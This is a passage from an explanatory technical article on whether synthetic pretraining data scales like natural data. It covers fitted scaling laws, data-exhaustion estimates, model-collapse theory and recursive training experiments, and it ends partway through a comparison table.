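# Does Synthetic Pretraining Data Scale Like Real Data?

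## What a scaling law says and what counts as synthetic data

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a neural network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers first worked them out for language models trained on text written by people. Developers now also train on synthetic data, which is text or images produced by another model, and researchers don't yet know how far the same formulas apply to it. The answer depends on the kind of synthetic data, how much natural data (text or images made by people or recorded from the world) remains in the training set, and what one measures.

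Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The training program feeds the network a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is about 0.8 words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

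Researchers usually measure success by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 13.5%. The loss on text kept out of training is called the validation loss. Losses aren't directly comparable between models that split text into different tokens, so some studies convert them to bits per byte, the prediction error per byte of text.

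Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOPs.

### The formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was a bottleneck. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor; doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. These first laws included no minimum loss, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves had to flatten above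 zero. The laws implied that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data.

Two years later a DeepMind team overturned that advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are as training proceeds: Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test the new rule they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget. Their formula has become the standard one:

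L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. It represents the entropy of natural text, the part that even an ideal predictor could not foresee. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow, while A and B set their scale.

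Hoffmann's team got the constants somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. The original fit, with E = 1.69 and β = 0.28, differed because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published exponent was rounded. The original values imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

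With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, 0.08 comes from the model's limited size and a little under 0.08 comes from limited data. Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens would lower the loss by less than 0.02, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in data. How large also depends heavily on the exponent. Halving the loss from limited data takes about 6.7 times as many tokens with the refitted exponent and more than 11 times as many with the original.

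None of these constants is universal. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on Dolma-3, an open training corpus, and got a floor of 1.35 and a data exponent of 0.435. Some of the difference from the earlier values reflects different test text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, says that the best balance of parameters and tokens also depends on the whole experimental setup behind the fit. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

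### Why developers want synthetic data

That practice uses up text quickly, and growing compute adds to the demand. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. If parameters and tokens share that growth equally, the need for data rises by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year. Training datasets have actually grown faster, at 2.7 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

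The supply of text written by people is growing slowly, if at all. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that web text grows by between zero and 10% a year. It puts the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of plain text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. They then kept the 10% to 40% of web text that they judged good enough to train on, and multiplied the result by up to five because developers can train on the same text for several epochs (full passes), though each further pass teaches the model less.

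On those trends, training runs would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Training small models on more data than is compute-optimal brings the date forward; Meta trained Llama 3 70B on ten times the compute-optimal amount. The later *AI in 2030* gives the same range for the stock, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and says frontier runs could exhaust it before 2030. The exact year deserves little weight, because the estimate of the stock spans a tenfold range and leaves out private messages, images and video. The mismatch in growth rates is much harder to dispute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) expresses it as the ratio of existing text to the text a compute-optimal run would need. It puts that ratio at around 10% for the next generation of frontier models, which it expects to need about 100 times more compute and ten times more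 data.

Synthetic data is the obvious candidate to fill the gap, since developers can use compute to generate more of it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it was poorly understood and had produced reliable gains only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

### Kinds of synthetic data

In rephrasing, a generator (the model that produces the synthetic data) rewrites an existing document in another style, for instance as a list of questions and answers or as a table. For textbook-style data, the developer gives the generator a topic or keyword instead of a document, and the generator writes a lesson, article or story about it. *BeyondWeb* (2025) calls the first approach "source rephrasing" and the second "generator-driven". Its examples of rephrasing are the WRAP method and the Nemotron-CC corpus, and its examples of the generator-driven approach are the data behind Microsoft's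 Phi models and the open Cosmopedia corpus. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a comparison based on more than 1,000 trained models, makes the same distinction between rephrased text and generated textbooks.

Question-answer pairs fall somewhere in between. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthLLM, a system built for mathematics. It selects good web documents on the subject, extracts concepts from several of them, recombines these at random, and has a language model write a new question around each combination. A language model also writes the answer. The question therefore draws on natural documents, while the answer comes mostly from what the generator learned in training.

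Generated images usually start from a caption, which a text-to-image model turns into a picture. The caption and picture then serve as a training pair for another model. A person may have written the caption, but the text-to-image model fills in every detail the caption leaves out.

For scaling, the important difference between these kinds is where their information comes from. Suppose a local newspaper's website gives the date on which a village flooded, and the page wasn't in the generator's training data. A rephrased copy of the page can carry the date into the new model. A textbook chapter generated from the keyword "floods" could include the date only by luck, because everything in it comes from the generator's weights (its parameters) and the prompt. The distinction is somewhat less clear in practice, because a generator can drop or garble details when it rephrases a page, and can add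 information from its own training data.

Rephrasing documents and generating text from scratch also have different limits on quantity. Rephrasing depends on the supply of source documents, and the tenth version of a page contains few facts that the first nine lacked. A generator can write an endless number of textbook chapters, but they are all samples from the same learned distribution and share its gaps. Theorists worry most about model collapse, the degradation of models trained on model output, when text is generated this way.

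### Four questions in one

"Scales like real data" could mean several things, and a kind of synthetic data might pass on one count and fail on another. It helps to ask four questions:

1. Does the loss follow the same form of curve, a power law that falls towards a floor?
2. Does it fall with the same exponent?
3. Does it fall towards the same floor?
4. At what exchange rate, that is, how many fresh natural tokens is one synthetic token worth?

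The standard formula may not hold even for natural text. Its data penalty does not depend on model size, so cutting the data from one amount to another should raise the loss of a small model and a large one equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that made repeated passes over 100 million to 400 million tokens. Having less data raised the loss more for larger models, and the standard formula fitted poorly. If repetition alone can cause this, synthetic data might too.

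To estimate the exchange rate, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis replace the data penalty in the formula with B/(D + ηD')^β, where D' is the number of extra tokens, whether repeated or synthetic, and η is their token effectiveness. An extra token helps as much as a fresh natural one when η = 1 and not at all when η = 0. This formula keeps the exponent and floor of natural data and puts the whole difference into η, so a lower η at larger scale may actually reflect a different exponent or a higher floor.

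An invented example shows how the questions interact. A model trained on D billion tokens of natural data has a validation loss of 2.00 + 1.0·D^(-0.3), and the same model trained on D billion synthetic tokens has a loss of 2.10 + 0.8·D^(-0.3). The two curves have the same form and exponent, but the synthetic one has a smaller coefficient and a higher floor.

| Training tokens (billions) | Loss, natural | Loss, synthetic | Natural tokens that one synthetic token is worth |
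|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 0.21 |

At 1 billion tokens the synthetic data is clearly better. The curves cross near 10 billion, and by 1,000 billion the synthetic data is clearly worse. The gap keeps widening after that, because even an unlimited supply of this synthetic data would never bring the loss below its floor of 2.10, which about 2,150 billion natural tokens would reach. If the two floors were equal, each synthetic token would be worth about 2.1 natural ones at every scale. An exchange rate measured at a single size is therefore of little use unless the floors are also known.

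A small experiment can therefore be misleading. A lab that compared the two datasets at 1, 2 and 4 billion tokens would see the synthetic data ahead every time, by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. The shrinking lead is a warning sign that a fitted curve might detect, but floors are hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues had 240 runs, and their estimate of E still had a standard error of 0.03. With two independent fits of that quality, a gap of 0.10 between the floors would be only a little over twice its own standard error. Most comparisons of synthetic and natural data involve far fewer runs, so a claim about which curve has the lower floor needs more support than a claim about which is lower at the sizes tested.

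### The choice of test set

All of this assumes a fixed test text, and changing that text can reverse the result. A standard identity from information theory explains why. Suppose the test text follows a distribution P, and a model has perfectly learned another distribution Q. The model's loss is then H(P) + KL(P‖Q). H(P) is the entropy of the test text, the lowest loss any model can reach. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using Q to predict P, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

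If P is natural text and Q is the generator's output, then a model trained on unlimited synthetic data ends up with a loss exactly KL(P‖Q) above the natural floor, which would be the 0.10 in the example. On held-out synthetic text, the synthetic-data model reaches the floor for that text and the natural-data model stays above it. Generated text also tends to be more regular than web text and therefore easier to predict, so a low loss on synthetic text may be weak evidence of the model's quality.

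Real test sets rarely match either training set. Kaplan and colleagues trained on one collection of web pages and also tested on books and Wikipedia. Loss on those other texts improved in parallel with loss on the web pages, with a roughly constant difference between them. If synthetic training data behaved the same way, the mismatch would look like a higher floor with the same exponent. But all of those texts were natural, so this result doesn't show what happens when a generator wrote the training data. Synthetic data could also have the lower floor, for example if the test set is clean explanatory prose and the natural training data is raw web text full of menus and advertisements.

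Developers want a model that does useful tasks, and validation loss is a stand-in for that. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls it an imperfect proxy and also checks its conclusions on such tasks. The proxy is more doubtful with synthetic data. A model trained on billions of tokens of neat questions and answers may do well on a question-answering benchmark partly because it has learned the format, while its loss on ordinary web text gets worse.

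## Theory: why data sampled from a model should stop helping

A few facts appear on millions of web pages, but most are rare, and the date on which a village flooded may be on just one. A generator learns the common facts but misses many of the rare ones, so a model trained only on its output should eventually run out of new things to learn. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a scaling law.

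### The double scaling law

Suppose we rank all facts from most common to rarest, and a random piece of natural text states the i-th fact with probability proportional to i^(-β), where β is greater than 1. This β is not the β in the standard scaling formula. The distribution is Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often people use different words. With β = 1.5, the hundredth fact is 1,000 times rarer than the first.

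Dohmatob and colleagues start with a simple learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2021, a lookup table with unlimited memory. It answers a question correctly if the relevant fact appeared at least once in its training data, and incorrectly otherwise. Questions about a fact come up as often as the fact does in natural text, so the learner's error is the total probability of the facts missing from its training data.

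With natural data, this error follows a power law:

1. In T samples, a fact with probability p appears pT times on average. The learner has almost certainly seen the facts with p well above 1/T, and almost certainly hasn't seen those with p well below it.
2. The boundary is where i^(-β) = 1/T, which is at rank T^(1/β).
3. The total probability of all facts beyond a rank r is proportional to the integral of x^(-β) from r to infinity, and so to r^(-(β-1)).
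4. Setting r = T^(1/β) gives an error of order T^(-c), where c = (β-1)/β = 1 - 1/β.

Now suppose a generator has trained on T0 natural samples. By the same reasoning, it has seen the facts up to a rank of about k = T0^(1/β), and it never outputs anything rarer. A learner given T samples of its output misses two groups of facts. Those beyond rank k have a total probability of order k^(-(β-1)), which equals T0^(-c). Those within rank k that its own sample happened to leave out add a term of order T^(-c). The result is the double scaling law:

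error ≈ T^(-c) + T0^(-c)

The second term doesn't depend on T, so it is a floor that no amount of synthetic data can lower. The exponent is the same as for natural data.

With β = 1.5, c is one third. If all the constants are 1, a generator trained on a billion natural samples has seen the million most common facts, and the floor is 0.001. A learner trained on a billion synthetic samples has an error of 0.002. A trillion synthetic samples would lower the error only to 0.0011, whereas a trillion natural samples would lower it to 0.0001. About 750 million natural samples would also give 0.0011, so the trillion synthetic samples are worth slightly less than the billion natural ones that the generator trained on. A learner that already had those billion natural samples would gain nothing from the generator, because they contain every fact in the generator's output.

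### Thinner tails

Developers often deliberately remove rare material when they sample from a model. In top-p sampling, the program picks only from the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9, which cuts off the tail of the distribution. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, makes the tail thinner without cutting it off. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A tail of i^(-β) then becomes i^(-β'), with β' = β/τ. When τ is below 1, β' is larger than β, so rare facts become rarer.

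As before, after T samples the learner has seen the facts up to rank T^(1/β'). The facts beyond that rank still have their natural probability in the test, so the error is of order (T^(1/β'))^(-(β-1)), or T^(-(β-1)/β'). The error has no floor, but it falls more slowly than with natural data, where the exponent is the larger (β-1)/β. *A Tale of Tails* has the same formula but prints the condition as β' < β, which would make the tail thicker and the learning faster.

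At a temperature of 0.9, β' is 1.67 and the exponent drops from 0.33 to 0.30. The table compares the cut tail from the billion-sample generator with a thinned tail at this temperature.

| Samples | Error, natural | Error, tail cut | Error, tail thinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.00025 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 0.00003 |

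The small change in the exponent means that the thinned tail requires proportionally more samples as scale grows. Matching a billion natural samples takes ten billion from the thinned tail, and matching a trillion takes about 21 trillion. At a billion samples the cut and thinned tails give the same error, so researchers could not tell them apart from an experiment at that size alone.

The floor doesn't depend on the lookup table's unlimited memory. Dohmatob and colleagues proved similar laws for a model with limited memory, where its size adds a third term, and for a model in which each word can have many successors. If each generator trains on the previous one's output, the floor rises in proportion to the number of generations.

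### Adding natural data back

Suppose that a share π of the T training samples is natural and the rest comes from a generator that has seen only the k most common facts. The model can learn rarer facts only from the πT natural samples, which cover facts up to rank (πT)^(1/β). These samples add nothing new until that rank exceeds k, which happens when T is about k^β/π. The error therefore levels off until T reaches that size, then falls again as (πT)^(-c).

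In the worked example, with 1% natural data, the error levels off near 0.001 at around a billion samples and stays there until about 100 billion. By a trillion samples it falls to about 0.0005, but the 10 billion natural samples in the mix would reach that error on their own, so the synthetic data contributes almost nothing once the plateau ends.

Sampled data does help a learner that has much less natural data than the generator had. A learner with a million natural samples has an error of 0.01, and adding a billion samples from the generator cuts it to about 0.002.

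Developers could also collect the missing facts directly, but they would have to know where the generator's coverage stops. If the new data starts just beyond rank k, the natural scaling returns. If it starts at rank 2k, the facts between k and 2k stay missing and leave a floor of about 0.0003 in the example.

### Checks on divisors and on Llama 2

To test these predictions on neural networks, Dohmatob and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers written in some number base. Such a network learns a few divisors at a time and answers with the largest common divisor it has learned so far. For 210 and 140, it may answer 10 instead of 70. The team stopped training networks after 300 million correct examples, used them to label new pairs of integers, and trained new networks on those labels.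 The table shows how many GCDs up to 100 each network got right.

| Base | Generator | Synthetic, 90 million examples | Correct, 90 million | Synthetic, 1 billion | Correct, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 38 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 14 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

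After 90 million examples, networks trained on synthetic labels did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, perhaps because the generator's mistakes remove the hard cases and leave a cleaner signal. After a billion, every network trained on synthetic labels had learned exactly as many GCDs as its generator, while those trained on correct labels had learned more. This is strong evidence of a floor on error, at least in a task where each question has one right answer.

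The results for mixtures fit the theory less well. In base 2023, networks first outperformed the generator after 530 million examples with no synthetic labels, 715 million with 9%, 790 million with 27% and 1,140 million with 50%. If the plateau grows as 1/π, the last three figures should be about 580, 730 and 1,060 million, which is fairly close. Base 4913 showed no clear trend. At 73% synthetic labels, no network in any of the three bases tested outperformed its generator, although most runs lasted for around 3 billion examples and the same rule predicts about 2 billion for base 2023. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that these networks were still on the plateau. Another possible explanation is that the generator gives wrong answers for the hard divisors instead of just leaving them out. At 73%, most of the labels for pairs with those divisors are wrong, so a network that picks the likeliest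 answer would keep getting them wrong however long it trained.

The check on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, is closer to practice but harder to interpret. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 2.2 million passages of Wikipedia text, used it to generate new 32-token endings for the passages, and fine-tuned fresh copies on those endings. The synthetic endings helped at first, but the benefit tapered off as their number grew. Mixing in 2% natural endings brought back the late improvement that the theory predicts. However, Llama 2 had already been trained on an enormous amount of natural text, and the fine-tuning adjusted only 0.06% of its parameters. The team also sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which cuts off the tail by design, and a temperature of 0.9, which thins it. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but can't show how large the effect would be in pretraining.

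### When the synthetic data is wrong

In the lookup-table model, synthetic data has gaps but no errors, so some natural data is enough to end the plateau. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies synthetic data that contradicts the natural data. In that case, even a small amount of synthetic data puts a permanent floor under the model's error.

Their main model is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding up the results. Natural and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs, but their labels come from different weights, plus random noise of variance σ². The mismatch c² is the average squared difference between the two sets of labels before noise. If a share s of n examples is synthetic, and n is much larger than d, the error on natural data is approximately:

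error ≈ σ²d/n + s²c²

The first term is the usual penalty for limited data. The second arises because the regression fits one set of weights to both sources. With enough data, the fitted weights lie a fraction s of the way from the natural weights to the synthetic ones. The predictions are then off by s times the mismatch, which gives a squared error of s²c².

"Model collapse" in this paper means that the error stops falling as the training set grows, not that the model starts producing nonsense. According to the abstract, 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause it. That is correct, but the resulting error floor is only 0.0001c². With σ² and c² both equal to 1 and 100 inputs, the data penalty doesn't fall to that level until there are a million examples. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 100 times higher, and the data penalty falls to it at 10,000 examples.

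The mismatch also depends on how the generator learned. If its only flaw is that it trained on a limited number n0 of natural examples, c² is about σ²d/n0, and the floor equals the data penalty when n = n0/s². At that point, the learner's training set is 100 times larger than the generator's if 10% of the data is synthetic, and 10,000 times larger if 1% is. A small synthetic share is therefore a serious problem only if the learner has far more data than its generator had, or if the generator has flaws that more data wouldn't fix, which could include a small network or a low sampling temperature.

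The experiments show flattening more clearly for images than for text. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error of small networks fell more slowly and then levelled off as the synthetic share rose. For small language models trained on children's stories, synthetic text delayed improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues expected a plateau there but didn't reach one. A larger model, Mixtral, wrote even the "natural" stories in that test.

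### Weighting the two sources

The regression above counts every example equally. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) examines what happens when the developer instead chooses how much weight to give each source. The "surrogate" data can be synthetic or come from a different natural source.

Their simplest example is estimating the d averages of a distribution from n natural samples and m surrogate samples, where every measurement has noise of variance 1. Let R be the squared distance between the natural and surrogate averages. Pooling all the samples gives an error of:

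(m/(n+m))²·R + d/(n+m)

As m grows, this approaches R, as if the natural data weren't there. With a weight of a on the surrogate average and 1 - a on the natural one, the error is instead:

a²R + (a²/m + (1-a)²/n)·d

Choosing the best a and rearranging gives an error of d/(n + M), where M = d/(R + d/m), which is the error that n + M natural samples would give. Surrogate data therefore always reduces the error, but no amount of it helps more than d/R additional natural samples would. With 100 averages to estimate and R = 0.01, an unlimited supply is equivalent to 10,000 natural samples. That halves the error for someone who already has 10,000 natural samples, but reduces it by only about 1% for someone who has a million.

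If the surrogate data comes from a generator that learned the averages from n0 natural samples, R is about d/n0. Then M = n0·m/(n0 + m), and each synthetic sample is worth n0/(n0 + m) natural ones on average. This ratio is the token effectiveness η, and it falls as the developer generates more. It is one half when m equals n0 and about 0.09 when m is ten times n0. Even an unlimited supply is worth only n0 natural samples, the size of the generator's training set. The lookup-table model has a similar ceiling, although its mathematics is quite different. The result here assumes that the learner's natural samples are separate from the generator's, and the synthetic data is worth nothing if they are the same samples.

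Surrogate data can help even when it has nothing to do with the target. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a statistical result showing that when there are three or more averages to estimate, pulling the estimates slightly towards any fixed point makes them more accurate overall. In practice, a developer would find the best weight for the surrogate data by testing several on held-out natural data.

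*Strong Model Collapse* objects that any fixed weight on the synthetic data still leaves a floor on the error, and that the best weight shrinks to zero as the natural data grows. Both points follow from the formula above, but they apply to a developer with an unlimited supply of natural data, who has little reason to generate synthetic data. When the stock of natural data is fixed, the best weight stays above zero and the synthetic data still helps, by a bounded amount.

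Jain and colleagues tested their approach on existing natural datasets rather than model output. For example, they supplemented IMDB film reviews with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or Goodreads, and one set of labelled photographs with another. Their scaling law predicted the errors well, even though it uses a single exponent for both sources and the measured exponents often differed somewhat. They warn that the law would fail if the exponents were far apart.

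### Using synthetic data first

The order of training also matters, according to Li and Zou (2026) in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. They analysed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step-by-step training method also used for neural networks, with each example seen once. As in *Strong Model Collapse*, the natural and synthetic examples have the same inputs but different true weights.

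If synthetic and natural examples are mixed in random order, the error levels off at a floor proportional to the square of the synthetic share, because the synthetic examples keep pushing the weights in the wrong direction until training ends. If all the synthetic examples come first, there is no floor, even with the same share of each. The synthetic examples then affect only the weights from which training on natural examples starts, and that training gradually removes their effect.

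A model with a single weight shows when the first stage is worth having. Say that the true weight is θ, training starts from w0, and the synthetic examples point to θ + δ with noise of variance σ². A first stage of M synthetic examples improves the final result if and only if:

δ² + σ²/M < (w0 - θ)²

The synthetic data helps only if it leaves the weight closer to the truth than the starting point w0 was. If w0 is off by 1, δ is 0.9 and σ² is 1, this takes at least six synthetic examples. If δ is 1.1, no number of examples is enough. The benefit also shrinks as the second stage gets longer, because enough natural data corrects even a bad start. So two-stage training removes the floor, but in the long run the error still depends on the amount of natural data.

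Model size matters mainly when natural and synthetic data are mixed. A small model can't represent every difference between the two sources, so it learns only part of the synthetic error. A larger model fits the natural data better but also learns more of the synthetic error, which raises the floor towards its maximum. *Strong Model Collapse* likewise found that poor synthetic data usually harms larger models more, though its theory predicts that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

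Li and Zou also trained language models of 16 million to 51 million parameters on Wikipedia text and on the output of a small generator. Two-stage training came closer to the natural-only result than mixing did, which matches the direction of the theory's prediction. With a fixed amount of natural text, a first stage on good synthetic text lowered the final loss, while one on very random text raised it.

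### Can computation create information?

A general argument from information theory underlies all these ceilings. The world determines what people write, the generator learns from part of that writing, and the synthetic text comes from the generator. The data processing inequality, a theorem about such chains, implies that the synthetic text can't contain more information about the world than the generator's training data did.

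In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a poor guide to what a real model can learn, because the theorem doesn't account for limits on computation. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, so a million recorded games would add nothing. Real learners can't do that. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started with the rules of its games and no human examples, and became better than any human by playing against itself. Standard information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because a short program can describe both the rules and the training method.

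Another of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule turns the cells of a grid on and off, and moving shapes emerge. An observer with enough computing power could predict the grid by applying the rule over and over. One with less does better to learn the shapes and how they behave, and so gains knowledge that isn't written in the rule.

Their proposed measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Pure noise scores close to zero because the loss never falls, and very repetitive text also scores low because the loss falls almost at once. Text with many layers of pattern scores high. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't indicate whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

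The reply is convincing for anything that can be worked out, such as proofs, calculations, programs and game strategies. A generator can spend a lot of computation on a problem and write down the result, so the learner doesn't have to repeat that computation. But the reply doesn't apply to facts that nobody can deduce, such as the date of the village flood. AlphaZero also got reliable feedback on its own play, because the rules of the game determined who had won. Ordinary sampling from a language model provides no such check, so wrong answers go into the training set along with the right ones.

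### How rephrasing differs

The theory fits textbook-style data best. Rephrasing breaks several of its assumptions.

The first assumption is that the generator can output only facts it has learned, which isn't true when it has a document to copy from. Suppose that a fraction r of the facts in each document survives the rewriting, and that common and rare facts are equally likely to survive. A learner with T rewritten documents then has an error of order (rT)^(-c), with the natural exponent and no floor from the generator. In the worked example, if 80% of the facts survive, the error is only about 8% higher than with the original documents. The error falls more slowly with T if rare facts are more likely to get lost. If the chance that a fact survives falls with its rank i as i^(-0.1), the tail becomes thinner and the exponent drops from 0.33 to 0.31. In both cases, the limit now comes from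 the number of source documents instead of the generator's training set.

The regression results also assume that the natural training data comes from the same distribution as the test data, so only the synthetic data can differ from the test distribution. Raw web pages often don't match that distribution, and rewriting them may reduce the mismatch.

Finally, the lookup table learns a fact completely the first time it appears, so rephrasing documents it has already seen would never help it. Real networks do gain from repeated text, so a new wording of a familiar fact may help them, but only experiments can show how much.

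## Training on the output of models trained on model output

The results so far mostly concern one round of synthetic data. In a recursive experiment, researchers train a model on natural data, sample a new dataset from that model, train a second model on the samples, and repeat. The design imitates a future in which models write much of the web and developers scrape it without checking which text came from models.

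### The experiment behind the alarm

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published the best-known version of this experiment in Nature, as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta had already pretrained, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the chain for nine generations.

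Fine-tuning on the natural articles lowered perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, from 115 to 34. Later generations that saw no natural data lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which most likely means that their perplexity rose by that much. A rise of 20 points from 34 adds about 0.46 to the loss. That is a lot, but these models still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125M had before any fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the natural data, performance got only slightly worse.

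The samples deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety.

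The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the results worse. Beam search tracks several likely continuations and outputs the likeliest, so rare material disappears much as it does at a low sampling temperature. Penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity. More importantly for scaling, every generation trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show how the loss would respond to more data.

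### How the errors add up

Even a perfect learner loses rare facts when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose that each model generates facts with the same probability as they appear in its training data, that every dataset is the same size, and that the date of a village flood appears once in the original natural dataset. The next dataset has about a 37% chance of omitting the date, and once omitted, it can't return. The chance that it has disappeared after ten rounds is 84%, compared with 18% for a fact that started with ten mentions.

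Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, worked out the accumulation of errors for linear regression, the same kind of model as in *Strong Model Collapse*. Each of n generators in a row learns d weights from T0 examples that the previous one labelled, with noise of variance σ². A final learner then trains on T examples from the last generator. If T and T0 are much larger than d, the result follows in three steps:

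1. The first generator's weights miss the true ones by a random error with an average squared size of σ²d/T0.
2. The second generator treats the first one's weights as the truth, and misses them by another independent error of the same size.
3. The squares of independent errors add up, so the last generator is off by nσ²d/T0, and the final learner adds its own error of σ²d/T.

The total is:

error ≈ σ²d/T + n·σ²d/T0

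The first term is the clean error, which the learner would also have with natural data. The second is a floor that rises in proportion to the number of generations, as in the lookup-table model. Ten generations give the same floor as one generator trained on a tenth of the natural data.

The damage is worse if the generators have fewer training examples than weights. In one of the paper's cases, each generator learned 300 weights from 150 examples. If every round uses new inputs, half of the signal (measured by the squared size of the weights) disappears each round, even without noise, leaving only 3% after five rounds. If every round reuses the same inputs, the loss happens only once.

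Many regressions include a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and developers normally weaken it as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that, with synthetic labels, a penalty tuned for natural data can make the error rise as the dataset grows. A stronger penalty prevents the rise, but the error then depends on how much natural data the first generator had and how many generations followed.

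### Keeping the old data

In all of these chains, each new dataset replaces the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that existing web data remains available after a model is trained. They studied chains in which synthetic data accumulates alongside the natural data and each new model trains on all of it.

In the regression model, the error after n models is then:

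error ≈ (σ²d/T)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here T is the number of examples added in each round. The examples from round i make up 1/i of the dataset when they enter it, so their noise shifts the weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each model trains only on output from the latest generator, but the dataset still grows by T examples a round, the terms are 1/i and the error grows without bound, though only logarithmically.

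With 100 weights, 10,000 examples a round and σ² equal to 1, the errors are roughly as follows:

| Models in the chain | Replace | Replace, growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.052 | 0.0163 |

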